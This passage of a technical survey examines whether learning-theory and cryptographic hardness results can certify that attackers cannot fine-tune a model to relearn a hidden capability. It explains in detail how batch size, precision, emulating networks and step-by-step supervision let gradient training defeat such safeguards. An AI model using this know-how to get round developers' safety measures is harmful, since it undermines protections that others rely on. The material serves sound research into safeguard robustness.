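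$$(1-\delta)(1-\varepsilon) - \tfrac{1}{2} - \frac{m}{2^n}.$$

With $\varepsilon = \delta = 0.01$, the gap is about 0.48. Even a learner that reliably reached 51% accuracy would produce a gap of about 0.01, far too large for a secure PRF. So if the PRF is secure, no polynomial-time learner does noticeably better than guessing.

The argument does not depend on how the learner works, so it covers gradient descent on any architecture, equation solvers, search programs and combinations of them. It also allows any predictor that runs in polynomial time. Since $D$ chooses its own inputs, the argument also covers attackers who can request labels for inputs of their choice.

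The Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), a widely used cipher, is a natural candidate for $F_k$. The 10,000 steps of fine-tuning in the earlier example took about $2^{62}$ operations. If such a run learned one output bit of AES under an unknown 128-bit key, it would distinguish AES from a random function in that many operations, whereas trying every key takes up to $2^{128}$ trials.

### Learning parity with noise

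Parities become a cryptographic problem once some labels are wrong. In learning parity with noise (LPN), the secret $s$ is a string of $n$ bits. Each example is a random string $a$ with the label

$$b = a \cdot s + e \pmod 2,$$

where $e$ is 1 with some probability $\eta$ below one half and 0 otherwise. The table shows seven examples for the secret 101, with one wrong label.

| Input $a$ | True parity | Label $b$ |
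|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 1 |
| 010 | 0 | 0 |
| 001 | 1 | 0 (wrong) |
| 110 | 1 | 1 |
| 011 | 1 | 1 |
| 101 | 0 | 0 |
| 111 | 0 | 0 |

Solving the first three equations gives the candidate 100, which matches only four of the seven labels. The true secret matches six, and no other candidate matches more than four. Checking all eight candidates is easy with three bits, but a 500-bit secret has $2^{500}$ candidates.

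Solving linear equations normally means adding them together to cancel unknowns, and each addition makes the noise worse. If one label in eight is wrong, the sum of two labels is wrong about 22% of the time, and the sum of $r$ labels is right with probability

$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-2\eta)^r.$$

A solver could instead draw 500 equations and hope that all are correct. At this noise rate the chance is about $10^{-29}$, so the solver would need about $10^{29}$ attempts on average.

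Blum, Kalai and Wasserman found a faster general attack in 2000, which uses a great many examples so that each sum needs few additions. For 500 bits, the attack splits the positions into six blocks of 72 and one of 68. It groups the examples that agree on the first block, then adds one example in each group to all the others, which cancels that block. Doing the same for the next five blocks leaves examples that involve only the last 68 bits. Each is a sum of 64 original examples, and its label is right with probability about $0.5 + 5 \times 10^{-9}$. Averaging over about $10^{18}$ of them is enough to identify the last 68 bits of the secret.

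Sorting needs more examples than averaging because each round uses up as many as $2^{72}$ of them, and the whole attack needs about $3 \times 10^{22}$. Fewer, larger blocks would require more examples for sorting, while more blocks would add more noise. With the best number of blocks, the time and the number of examples both grow as $2^{O(n/\log n)}$, only slightly slower than exponentially.

The attack also showed that some noise-tolerant learning algorithms fall outside the statistical query (SQ) model. If the hidden set lies within the first $\log N \log\log N$ positions of an $N$-bit input, the attack runs in polynomial time at a constant noise rate, although no efficient SQ learner exists. The hardness of full-length LPN is a stronger basis for a guarantee than SQ hardness, because non-SQ algorithms like this one have not solved it efficiently either.

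### Learning with errors and lattices

Learning with errors (LWE) replaces bits with whole numbers modulo some $q$. The label is again $a \cdot s + e$, but now $e$ is a small random number that is usually not zero. For example, the secret $(3, 5)$ and the input $(4, 7)$ give $12 + 35 = 47$, which is 13 modulo 17, and an error of 1 makes the label 14. Klivans and Sherstov, in *Cryptographic Hardness for Learning Intersections of Halfspaces*, call LWE a version of noisy parity over larger fields. The block attack still works, but each block has more possible values, so the attack's running time rises to $2^{O(n)}$ when $q$ is polynomial in $n$.

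The hardness of LWE is supported by a link to lattice problems, and LPN has no link of comparable strength. A lattice is the set of all integer combinations of some basis vectors, like the corners of a tilted grid. The shortest vector problem (SVP) is to estimate the length of a lattice's shortest nonzero vector to within a given factor. In GapSVP, the yes-or-no version, the task is to decide whether that length is below a threshold or far above it.

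Regev proved that an efficient algorithm for random LWE instances would yield an efficient quantum algorithm for approximating shortest vectors in every lattice. So if this approximation problem is hard for even a few lattices, random LWE instances are hard too. Klivans and Sherstov point out that factoring has no such equivalence between the worst case and the average case.

### From decryption to neural networks

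Kearns and Valiant connected these problems to learning through public-key encryption, where anyone can encrypt but only the holder of a private key can decrypt. An attacker who has only the public key can encrypt random bits and build a training set with the ciphertexts as inputs and the bits as labels. A learner that used this set to predict the bits in fresh ciphertexts with 60% accuracy would have partly learned to decrypt. Its rate of outputting 1 would be 20 percentage points higher on encryptions of 1 than on encryptions of 0. A secure system allows no such gap, so no efficient algorithm can learn a class that contains all of its decryption functions.

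Kearns and Valiant assumed that inverting the RSA encryption function, recognising squares modulo a composite number or factoring certain integers is hard. From this they proved that threshold circuits of constant depth are hard to learn. These circuits are neural networks with a fixed number of layers and units that are either on or off. The labels in their proof have no noise, but the inputs are ciphertexts.

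Klivans and Sherstov extended the argument to networks with a single hidden layer by using Regev's lattice-based encryption, which is simpler to decrypt. In one version, a ciphertext is a pair $(a, b)$, the private key is a vector $s$, and the message is 0 if $b - a \cdot s$ is closer to 0 than to $p/2$ modulo a prime $p$. They wanted to show that intersections of halfspaces are hard to learn. Each halfspace tests whether a weighted sum of the inputs exceeds a threshold, and the intersection outputs 1 only if every test succeeds.

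An intersection of polynomially many halfspaces cannot compute this decryption function, because the function contains a parity. Klivans and Sherstov got around this by choosing a distribution whose inputs include products of pairs of the original bits, so that a quadratic test on those bits becomes a linear test on the longer input. Intersections of quadratic tests can decrypt, so learning intersections of halfspaces on these longer inputs would break the encryption. The theorem applies to as few as $n^\epsilon$ halfspaces for any constant $\epsilon > 0$, assuming it is hard to approximate shortest vectors to within a factor of about $n^{1.5}$. The labels are again noise-free, but the inputs are contrived strings in which some bits are always products of others.

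### Networks with Gaussian inputs

For bell-curve inputs, the usual starting point is a continuous version of LWE, known as CLWE. The inputs $x$ are Gaussian vectors in $d$ dimensions, the secret is a random direction $w$ of length 1, and the label is

$$z = \gamma\,(w \cdot x) + \xi \pmod 1,$$

where $\xi$ is small Gaussian noise. The problem is to tell such samples from ones whose labels are random. Bruna and colleagues proved that if $\gamma$ is at least $2\sqrt{d}$ and the noise is only polynomially small, an efficient algorithm for this would yield an efficient quantum algorithm for GapSVP within polynomial factors.

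Song, Zadik and Bruna (2021) used CLWE to show that a single periodic neuron, such as $\cos(2\pi\gamma\, w \cdot x)$, is hard to learn. They replace each label $z$ with $\cos(2\pi z)$. If $z$ was computed from a hidden direction $w$, the new labels are the neuron's outputs with small errors. If $z$ was random, the new labels are independent of $x$, and no predictor can beat a constant. A trained learner's loss on fresh samples therefore shows which case holds.

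The errors in these labels depend on the input, so the theorem covers only learners that tolerate small errors chosen by an adversary. The hardness result needs some noise, because Song, Zadik and Bruna also gave a polynomial-time algorithm that learns the cosine neuron when the noise is exponentially small. The algorithm uses lattice reduction, a method for finding short vectors in a lattice, and is neither a gradient method nor an SQ algorithm. An attacker with exact labels could therefore use it to learn a function that gradient descent fails to learn.

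Li and colleagues replaced adversarial noise with ordinary Gaussian noise and the periodic neuron with a standard network. They added enough independent noise to each label to mask the original error. They also chose a periodic function that a single hidden layer of ReLU units, which output $\max(z, 0)$, can reproduce exactly over a bounded range. A zigzag wave, for example, consists of straight pieces, so one unit per corner is enough. In 10,000 dimensions with $\gamma = 200$, about 3,600 units would reproduce such a wave for all but about seven in a million inputs.

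One proof shows that no efficient algorithm can predict even slightly better than a constant when learning networks with somewhat more than $\sqrt{d \log d}$ hidden units, assuming that no polynomial-time quantum algorithm solves GapSVP within polynomial factors. The result holds for any polynomially small amount of noise, but leaves open whether some noise-sensitive algorithm works when the noise is exponentially small.

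*Hardness of Noise-Free Learning for Two-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks* (Chen, Gollakota and colleagues, 2022) removes the noise but requires another layer. It starts from learning with rounding (LWR), in which the label is $a \cdot s$ modulo $q$, rounded to a coarser scale. The rounding hides the secret $s$ much as random errors would, but it is a fixed function that a network can compute.

The step from bits to Gaussian inputs improves on a method by Daniely and Vardi. It replaces each bit in a labelled string with the absolute value of a Gaussian draw, giving it a plus sign for 1 and a minus sign for 0. If the bits were random, the result is an ordinary Gaussian vector. Because a ReLU network is continuous, its output cannot jump when an input crosses zero, so the target network reduces its output towards zero whenever an input is too close to zero. That correction does not depend on the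 secret, so anyone with the original examples can produce correctly labelled Gaussian ones. A learner for the network would therefore also solve the original problem.

Chen and colleagues show that a polynomial-time learner could be used to solve LWR in quasi-polynomial time, roughly $n^{\log n}$, which grows faster than any polynomial but far slower than an exponential. The result applies only to learners that reach a polynomially small squared error, so it does not rule out learning a rough approximation. The table compares the assumptions and conclusions.

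| Result | Problem assumed hard | Inputs | Label noise | Hard to learn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kearns and Valiant | RSA, recognising squares or factoring | Ciphertexts | None | Constant-depth threshold circuits |
| Klivans and Sherstov | Approximate shortest vectors | Specially built bit strings | None | Intersections of $n^\epsilon$ halfspaces |
| Song, Zadik and Bruna | CLWE | Gaussian | Small, adversarial | One periodic neuron |
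| Chen and colleagues | LWR, even in quasi-polynomial time | Gaussian | None | Two hidden layers, to small error |
| Li and colleagues | GapSVP for quantum computers | Gaussian | Small, Gaussian | One hidden layer, even slightly |

Chen and colleagues also consider a learner that can ask for the network's output on any input it chooses. An attacker who can query another model that already has the desired skill is in a similar position. An efficient algorithm can learn networks with one hidden layer from such queries, so these networks offer no protection. But some networks of constant depth can compute PRFs, and these remain hard to learn to within a small constant error if either LWE or the decisional Diffie–Hellman problem is hard. The latter concerns powers in a group, and versions of it underlie much of elliptic-curve encryption.

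### How firm the assumptions are in December 2026

The number-theoretic assumptions are now the least secure. A large quantum computer would factor integers efficiently, and the assumptions may also be vulnerable to attacks run on ordinary computers. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that their unreleased models had found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithm but said the findings did not affect the US government's post-quantum standards, which are meant to withstand quantum computers. Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, quotes Matthew Prince of the internet company Cloudflare, who had received a briefing and pointed to RSA and elliptic curves.

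If Prince is right, the findings bear on the assumptions of Kearns and Valiant and on elliptic-curve versions of Diffie–Hellman. The companies are withholding their methods, so outsiders cannot tell whether the attacks run in polynomial time, which would be necessary to refute those assumptions. Even if the assumptions were refuted, much of the learning theory would still hold, because Klivans and Sherstov derive hardness for threshold networks from lattice problems and the theorem about chosen queries can rely on LWE alone.

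On 30 November, Anthropic released four papers that bear on the lattice assumptions, with results that an internal version of its model Claude had found. According to Martin (2026), in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, one paper describes a quantum attack and the other three support the security of lattice-based encryption. The attack applies to module lattices, whose repeating algebraic pattern makes encryption faster and keys smaller. The size of a module lattice is described by the degree $n$ of each structured block and the number of blocks, called the rank $k$. CIRG gives the running time as $n^{\mathrm{poly}(k)\log n}$ for a family called power-of-two cyclotomic rings, which is quasi-polynomial at a fixed rank.

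The encryption standard ML-KEM and the signature standard ML-DSA both use this family, with a degree of 256. They reach higher security levels by raising the rank, while the attack's advantage grows with the degree. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, explains that the attack becomes useful only at degrees far above the 256, 512 or 1,024 used in lattice standards. CIRG estimated that even at the smallest standard key sizes the attack would take far more than $2^{1000}$ quantum operations. The expression $n^{\log_2 n}$ is only $2^{64}$ at $n = 256$, so the gap comes from terms that asymptotic notation leaves out.

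The attack does not affect the learning theorems. The results of Klivans and Sherstov; Song, Zadik and Bruna; and Li and colleagues all rely on the hardness of problems on general lattices, which an attack on lattices with a special pattern does not solve. Chen and colleagues use LWR without the module structure. CIRG also regards the rest of Anthropic's findings as meaningful evidence for the security of mainstream unstructured systems. If a similar attack did work on unstructured lattices, its quasi-polynomial running time would still not contradict an assumption that rules out only polynomial-time attacks, but the guarantee would be much weaker at any given size.

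*A Provable Subexponential-Time Algorithm for LWE from $n+o(n)$ Samples* (Hu, 2026) also makes some progress against unstructured LWE, with an algorithm that runs in time $2^{\Theta(n/\ln\ln n)}$, slightly less than exponential. It handles very small errors with a polynomial modulus, or polynomial errors with a quasi-polynomial modulus. Neither case covers the version of LWE that Klivans and Sherstov use, which has polynomial errors and a polynomial modulus. The algorithm is also far too slow to contradict the theorems' assumptions. Most of the theorems assume only that no polynomial-time algorithm exists, and Chen and colleagues' theorem assumes that no quasi-polynomial-time one does.

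Attacks on particular systems can advance much faster. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that its Mythos model had, after 60 hours of work, improved the best-known attack on HAWK, a lattice-based signature scheme that experts had reviewed for two years. CyberScoop reports that the attack uses a hidden symmetry of HAWK's lattice and halves the effective key strength. None of the learning theorems above depends on HAWK. OECD's *Anthropic's Claude AI Uncovers Cryptographic Vulnerabilities, Raising Security Concerns* (2026) reports that the same round of work also found weaknesses in AES, but only in reduced versions of the cipher.

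The Exponential Time Hypothesis, a well-known hardness assumption, was disproved in October. It held that 3-SAT, the problem of satisfying a list of three-part logical conditions on $n$ variables, takes exponential time in $n$. Anthropic disproved it in *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), and OpenAI did so independently. Any learning bound that depended on the hypothesis is no longer supported, although the theorems described here did not use it. The result has no practical effect for now. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculates that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses. *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors* (2026), which ChatGPT wrote with prompting from the cryptographer Nigel Smart, uses the same ideas to give a conditional attack on some structured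 forms of LWE, which also has no practical use.

A cryptographic construction can fail even when the assumption behind it holds. Olejnik and Naskrecki (2026), in *AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis*, used AI agents to find failures in eight published constructions, and in every case the underlying assumption remained intact. One was a commitment scheme, which should bind its user to a single hidden message, but a commitment could be opened to any message. A developer who built a safeguard on LWE would need a correct proof that breaking the safeguard requires solving LWE, and an implementation that meets every condition of that proof.

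## Which gradient-based attackers the lower bounds cover

An attacker can find the hidden set of a noiseless parity almost instantly by solving linear equations. Limiting the guarantee to attackers who train by gradient descent does not remove this weakness, because the attacker can still choose the batch size, numerical precision, network and starting weights. Whether the statistical-query (SQ) bounds apply to a gradient method depends on these choices.

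### Solving a parity by elimination

Let $s_i$ be 1 if position $i$ belongs to the hidden set and 0 otherwise. If $y$ is 1 for an odd label and 0 for an even one, each example gives an equation

$$x_1 s_1 + x_2 s_2 + \dots + x_n s_n = y \pmod 2.$$

Suppose there are three bits, and the inputs 110, 101 and 111 have the labels odd, odd and even. The equations are

$$s_1 + s_2 = 1, \qquad s_1 + s_3 = 1, \qquad s_1 + s_2 + s_3 = 0.$$

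Adding the first equation to the second cancels $s_1$ and leaves $s_2 + s_3 = 0$, because $1 + 1 = 0$ modulo 2. Adding the first to the third leaves $s_3 = 1$. So $s_2 = 1$ and $s_1 = 0$, which means the hidden set contains positions 2 and 3. A fourth example with the input 011 would add no information, because its equation is the sum of the first two.

This procedure is Gaussian elimination. With 100 bits it needs 100 independent equations, and a few extra examples make up for any redundant ones. A wrong candidate set agrees with each random example half the time, so the chance that any of the $2^{100}$ candidates except the true one fits 110 examples is below $2^{100}/2^{110}$, or about one in a thousand. Elimination takes about $100^3$, or a million, bit operations, while an SQ learner with a tolerance of $10^{-6}$ needs about $10^{18}$ queries for the same task. Wrong labels would make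 elimination fail, but the developer does not control the labels in the attacker's data.

### Gradient descent that runs other algorithms

Abbe and Sandon proved that stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with one example per step can carry out elimination, or any other efficient learning algorithm. If some algorithm solves a learning problem in polynomial time, then SGD on some polynomial-size network reaches almost the same accuracy in polynomially many steps. The network's initial weights depend on the algorithm but not on the target function.

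Part of the network is a logic circuit that training never alters. Its units output 2 for any input above 1.5 and $-2$ for any input below $-1.5$. The output is constant in those ranges, so the weights leading into a unit have zero gradient. To compute the AND of two such outputs, a unit adds them and subtracts 2. This gives an input of 2 if both are 2, and $-2$ or $-6$ otherwise, so the input always falls in one of those ranges.

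Other weights act as memory, each storing one bit as its sign. The circuit can open or close the paths from each of these weights to the network's output. While a weight's paths are closed, its gradient is zero and it keeps its value. If a path is open and the network gives a wrong answer, one step reverses the weight's sign, because the learning rate is just large enough to do so.

A correct output produces no gradient, so the network can store an example only when its output is wrong. The circuit therefore guesses the label at random and outputs the opposite. If the guess is right, the output is wrong, and the gradient step stores the example with its correct label.

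For a parity on 100 bits, the memory has room for 100 examples of 101 bits each, plus a seven-bit counter. When a new input arrives, the circuit checks whether it is a sum of inputs already in memory. If so, the network outputs the sum of their labels. If not, the circuit tries to store the example, which succeeds half the time. After about 200 gradient steps, each on one example, the network can label any input. The SQ bound does not apply here because each gradient comes from a single example. If it did apply, a network with a million weights would require about $10^{12}$ steps at a tolerance of $10^{-6}$.

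The construction tolerates small arithmetic errors. Abbe and Sandon's theorem allows an error of up to $1/(n^2T)$ in every weight at each of $T$ steps, or $5 \times 10^{-7}$ for $n = 100$ bits and $T = 200$ steps. They also describe a network that emulates a general-purpose learner, so its builder need not know in advance which algorithm suits the problem.

### Batch size and precision

Most training averages the gradient over a batch of examples, which hides the details of each one. How much it hides depends on how precisely the computer records the average. Abbe, Kamath and colleagues (2021), in *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning*, worked out this relationship for batches of $b$ fresh examples. In their model, the trainer limits each component of the gradient to the range from $-1$ to 1 and rounds it to a multiple of $p$, the precision. They proved that:

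- if $b < 1/(8p)$, gradient descent on a suitable network is as powerful as PAC learning, so it can do whatever an algorithm with individual examples can do;
- if $b$ is well above $\log(n)/p^2$, gradient descent is no more powerful than SQ learning, whatever the network.

It is not known what happens between the two thresholds.

The lower threshold comes from counting. In a batch of $b$ examples, the fraction with a given yes-or-no property is a multiple of $1/b$, so a learner that knows it to within $1/(2b)$ can recover the exact count. Encoding the question in a gradient requires precision four times finer, which gives $1/(8b)$. The learner can then extract a single example bit by bit. It counts how many examples in the batch begin with a one, picks the first bit at random in proportion to the counts, and continues with a new batch and a longer prefix. Once only one example in a batch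 matches the prefix, the counts give its remaining bits. By the paper's formula, extracting 110 examples of 100 bits takes about 2.2 million gradient steps if the learner accepts an added error of 0.1, after which it can solve for the target function by Gaussian elimination.

Above the upper threshold, the batch average is almost always so close to the average over the whole distribution that rounding removes the difference. An SQ oracle with tolerance $p/8$ could then supply the same gradients. *The Power of Random Features and the Limits of Distribution-Free Gradient Descent* (2025) restates this result as a conversion from batch training to SQ learning, with one query per weight per step and a small loss of accuracy.

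| Precision | As strong as PAC learning if $b$ is below | $1/p^2$, before the log factor |
|---|---|---|
| 8 bits | 32 | 65,536 |
| 16 bits | 8,192 | $4.3 \times 10^9$ |
| 24 bits | 2.1 million | $2.8 \times 10^{14}$ |

The theorem's exact condition replaces $\log(n)$ with the logarithm of the number of weights times the number of steps, divided by the permitted error. For a million weights, a million steps and an error of 0.01, that factor is about 32. It raises the 8-bit figure to about two million examples per batch, times an unspecified constant. An attacker who did train this way would need at least about $3 \times 10^{23}$ queries under the parity bound with 100 bits and a tolerance of $2^{-11}$, or $3 \times 10^{17}$ steps for a network with a million weights.

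Typical fine-tuning uses batches much smaller than those. A batch of 32 is at the lower threshold for 8 bits and far below it for 24 bits, the number of significant bits in a 32-bit floating-point number. Floating-point numbers also represent small values more finely than the fixed grid in the theorem. An attacker can also use one example per step, in which case even 4 bits of precision are enough for the construction.

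The bound also does not cover an attacker who trains on all the data at once, if the data set is small. With a fixed set of $m$ examples, full-batch gradient descent can emulate any algorithm that uses those examples, provided that $p < 1/(8m)$. For 110 examples, 10 bits of precision are enough. Abbe, Kamath and colleagues can reduce full-batch training to SQ learning only for very large data sets, because each reuse of an example can reveal more about it. For a million weights, 1,000 steps and 8-bit precision, their condition requires about $4 \times 10^{14}$ examples, again up to an unspecified constant. Relearning attacks usually make several passes over a much smaller data set.

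Reusing data can also help ordinary networks. Under the squared loss, a first gradient step depends on the labels only through their correlations with functions of the input. *Neural network learns low-dimensional polynomials with SGD near the information-theoretic limit* (2024) shows that a second step on the same examples can depend on a nonlinear function of each label, so training can do better than lower bounds for correlational queries alone would allow. Reusing data does not help with parities, because their lower bound already covers general queries.

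*From Approximation to Emergence* concludes that the lower bounds apply most cleanly to gradient descent that averages over the whole distribution and then adds noise. Their relevance to other common methods is partly a matter of judgement. *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries* (2026) points out that no theorem extends SQ bounds to all "natural" algorithms such as SGD. It describes a problem in $d$ dimensions where the SQ bounds predict that learning requires polynomially many examples, but SGD easily succeeds with about $\log d$. A developer who relied on the SQ prediction there would greatly overestimate how many examples an attacker needs.

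### What ordinary training can and cannot learn

The emulating networks are very different from those people normally train. Abbe, Kamath and colleagues stress that their construction needs a carefully built network and a very particular initialization, and they do not believe that modern deep learning works this way. They prove that a suitable network exists for each efficient algorithm, not that every network can learn everything. In experiments by Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, ordinary networks already failed on random parities of about 30 bits, even though no one had chosen the batch size to satisfy an SQ theorem.

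Part of this difference comes from symmetry, since random starting weights treat all input positions alike. *On the non-universality of deep learning* (Abbe and Boix-Adserà, 2022) uses this symmetry to prove a lower bound for fully connected networks trained with noisy gradients.

Their bound gives useful numbers at moderate sizes. Let $\eta$ be the step size, $R$ the limit on the length of the network's gradient, $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the added noise and $T$ the number of steps. The quantity $\kappa$ measures how well a single function can correlate with all the versions of the target that reordering the inputs produces. For a parity, whose squared loss starts at 1 if the network outputs zero, the probability that training reduces the loss to $1 - \epsilon$ or less is at most

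$$\frac{\eta R}{2\sigma}\sqrt{T\kappa} + \frac{\kappa}{\epsilon}.$$

For the parity of 50 bits out of 100, $\kappa$ is one over the number of ways to choose the 50 bits, or about $10^{-29}$. Even if the noise is only a millionth of $\eta R$, the chance of reaching a loss of 0.99 within a billion steps is about one in 20,000. This holds for networks of any depth, even if the target is the parity of a single fixed set of bits. But for the parity of all 100 bits, $\kappa$ is 1 and the bound is useless.

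Abbe and Boix-Adserà also cover SGD with single examples and no added gradient noise, but only under a cryptographic assumption. Their target function is the sum of all the inputs modulo 8, where each input is $+1$ or $-1$. If the initial weights are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, reversing the signs of some inputs does not change how well the network learns. A network that could learn the function from noisy labels could therefore also learn it with an unknown pattern of sign reversals, which would solve learning parity with noise. So if that problem is hard, SGD on such a network cannot learn the function to high accuracy in polynomial time. The target has no secret key, but the theorem does not cover an attacker who starts from different weights or writes down the formula.

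Training can stall for reasons other than local minima, which are points where every small change makes the loss worse. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2026) studies tree tensor networks, which combine their inputs through a tree of simple multiplicative maps and can compute every parity. It proves that for any target such a network can express, every local minimum with the smallest possible weights is a global one. For parities, however, a half-learned solution can lie at an extremely flat saddle point. With 100 inputs, moving a distance $r$ from that point changes the loss only on the order of $r^{50}$, so a move of 0.1 changes it by around $10^{-50}$. Known guarantees that gradient descent escapes saddle points quickly do not cover ones this flat.

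Still, *Learning High-Degree Parities* (Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2024) shows that initialization can determine whether a network with one hidden layer learns the parity of all $n$ bits. With Gaussian weights, training fails, much as in Shoshani and Shamir's theorem. With hidden weights chosen at random from $+1$ and $-1$, a sufficiently wide network learns the parity perfectly in one step of full gradient descent, which needs to adjust only the output weights.

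The random signs work because the weighted sum of the inputs then determines how many inputs differ in sign from their weights. Whether that number is odd or even gives the parity of the input, up to a sign that is fixed for each hidden unit. If the units' response has an upper limit, the number of units needed grows as $n^2$, which is about 10,000 units for 100 bits, ignoring constants. This initialization is much simpler than a specially built computer. It also works for parities that leave out a fixed number of bits, but it does not help with the parity of a hidden set of half the bits, where the symmetry argument still applies.

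### Attackers who choose their method

An attacker who could build one of Abbe and Sandon's networks would find it easier to run the emulated algorithm directly, so their theorem matters mainly for how a developer states a certificate. A certificate that covers "every attack by gradient descent" would be false for noiseless parities, because that family includes networks that perform elimination. The developer would have to restrict the certificate to certain architectures, starting weights, batch sizes and levels of precision, all of which an attacker can change by editing a training script.

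The attacker can also change the update rule. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues show that ordinary gradient descent gets little signal in networks with flat activation functions, but that a different update rule solves the problem efficiently. Abbe and Sandon also prove that single-example SGD fails on parities if each step changes fewer than about $n/\log n$ weights. That result doesn't cover an attacker who updates all the weights, as most trainers do.

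A large parity might still stop someone who runs a standard fine-tuning script and gives up when it fails. The evidence for this is mostly experimental, because such scripts use small batches and start from trained weights, while the theorems about ordinary networks assume random initial weights. The protection would also be short-lived, because once one person recognises the parity and publishes the hidden set, everyone else can use it without training.

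Only the cryptographic results cover an attacker who can choose any method. Emulation does not weaken them, because training a polynomial-size network for polynomially many steps is itself an efficient algorithm.

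## Parities taught with intermediate steps: proofs and experiments

An attacker chooses the training data as well as the algorithm. The lower bounds for parities apply when each example consists of only an input and a final label, because averages over such examples contain almost no information about the hidden set. If the examples also show the steps of the computation, which is called intermediate supervision, gradient descent can need only a few updates to learn a parity that it fails to learn from labels alone.

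### Training on final answers alone

Networks do learn parities from final answers alone when the hidden set is small. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022) reported experiments with up to 30 input bits and up to four hidden positions. For each of 15 network configurations, at every batch size from 1 to 1,024, some learning rate let at least a fifth of the runs reach 100% accuracy within 100,000 steps. In nearly all of the networks, accuracy stayed at chance for a long time and then rose suddenly. The number of steps grew roughly as $n^{\alpha k}$, where $n$ is the number of input bits, $k$ is the number of hidden positions, and $\alpha$ is a small constant.

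Training was making progress before the sudden rise in accuracy, although the accuracy did not reflect it. Under random search, some of a million runs would have finished in much less than the typical time, but none did. Runs that shared their initial weights but saw different examples also took similar times.

A simplified network shows how this can happen. It multiplies $k$ weighted sums, each over its own group of inputs, and each group contains one hidden position. All the weights start at 1. Under the average gradient, only the weights on the hidden positions change, and their common value $w$ grows at the rate

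$$\frac{dw}{dt} = w^{k-1}.$$

Growth is slow at first and very fast later. With four groups of 100 inputs, the error stays above 49% for about 96% of the training time and then drops to zero. A developer who tests a safeguard by watching accuracy could therefore stop too early and record a failed attack shortly before it would have succeeded. The distance the weights have moved is a better sign of progress.

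With larger hidden sets, accuracy may never rise in practice. In *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, Kim and Suzuki (2024) trained a small transformer, the type of network behind current language models, on a 64-bit parity with 32 hidden positions. After 350 passes over 100,000 examples, its output was still close to zero for every input, which is no better than guessing. Adding layers did not help.

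### Splitting a parity into two-bit steps

Suppose a parity depends on eight hidden positions among 16 input bits. The top row of this table shows the bits at those positions in one example, and the intermediate steps combine them in pairs.

| Level | Values (1 means odd) |
|---|---|
| Hidden bits | 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 0 |
| Parities of two bits | 1, 0, 0, 1 |
| Parities of four bits | 1, 1 |
| Final answer | 0 |

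The example now has seven labels instead of one, and each is the parity of two earlier values. A learner with only the final label has to find the right set of positions among 12,870 possibilities, and nearly correct sets give it no hint. A learner with all seven labels can check all 120 pairs of input bits against the data to find the pair that produces a given two-bit parity. Later labels may also depend on earlier ones, which adds pairs to check, but finding all seven parities takes at most 1,211 checks. For 32 hidden positions among 64 bits, intermediate labels reduce the search from $1.8 \times 10^{18}$ possible sets to at most 96,751 pair checks.

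The steps can also add one hidden bit at a time, so that each result is the parity of the hidden bits added so far. Two successive results differ exactly when the new bit is 1, so they reveal its value. For a 100-bit parity with 50 hidden positions, one can identify every position without training by comparing these values with the inputs in 20 examples. The chance of any ambiguity is less than 0.5%. Wrong final labels make elimination fail, but they matter little here if the steps are correct, because they affect only the search for the last position.

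### A proof for transformers

Kim and Suzuki gave the first proof that gradient descent can teach a transformer parities from such steps. Earlier proofs covered recurrent networks. Their transformer has one attention layer, which computes each new value from a weighted average of earlier ones and then applies a fixed function $\phi$. With ones written as $-1$ and zeros as $+1$, this function satisfies $\phi(0) = -1$ and $\phi(\pm 1) = 1$, so that

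$$\phi\!\left(\frac{a+b}{2}\right) = ab.$$

The network can therefore compute any two-bit parity once it attends equally to the right two positions. Training only has to find them.

The proof uses teacher forcing, meaning that during training the network predicts each step from the correct earlier steps instead of its own. Fine-tuning on written solutions usually works this way too. At the start of training, the network attends equally to all earlier positions. For each pair of earlier values, the gradient then contains the average, over the examples, of the product of that pair and the target step. This product is always 1 for the pair that determines the target step. For other pairs, it is $-1$ about as often as 1, so the average is close to 0.

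This produces a term of order $1/n^2$ in the gradient for the weights on the right positions. With order $n^{2+\epsilon}$ training examples, for some constant $\epsilon > 0$, the noise is smaller than this term, so one large gradient step is enough. At test time the network generates all $k-1$ steps itself. Its error is at most of order $n^{-\epsilon/8}$, with probability at least $1 - \exp(-n^{\epsilon/2})$ over the training data.

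Kim and Suzuki also proved a lower bound for learning from final answers with a finite data set. The bound assumes small worst-case errors in the gradients and excludes methods that compare examples with one another, as elimination does. With about $n^{11+\epsilon}$ examples, learning takes more than roughly $n^{\epsilon/4}$ gradient steps. For $n = 100$ and $\epsilon = 4$, the bound is only 100 steps with $10^{30}$ examples, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The bound is exponential in $n$ only when the number of examples is also exponential in $n$.

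Kim and Suzuki's experiments are better evidence of a gap at practical sizes. With teacher forcing, the network learned the 64-bit parity that it had failed to learn through direct training. When it had to build on its own steps during training, errors accumulated and the final answers never rose above chance. A filter that blanked out later steps until the earlier ones were informative solved this problem. They proved that training with this filter needs only $\log_2 k$ updates for $k$ hidden positions, or five for 32, if it also rounds the weights to whole numbers and lets each step use only results from lower levels.

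### Answering without writing the steps

Two papers from 2026 prove that a transformer can learn a parity from written steps and then learn to answer directly, a process called internalization. The final network computes a function that training on final answers failed to find. The network could therefore represent the function all along, and the obstacle was finding the right weights.

In *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) use a transformer with $\log_2 k$ layers, one for each level of pairwise results. Training starts with all the steps visible, and each later stage replaces one more level of steps with padding. The layers trained so far compute the missing values internally, and the next layer learns the level above. Each stage takes one gradient step on a fresh batch of order $n^{2+\epsilon}$ examples.

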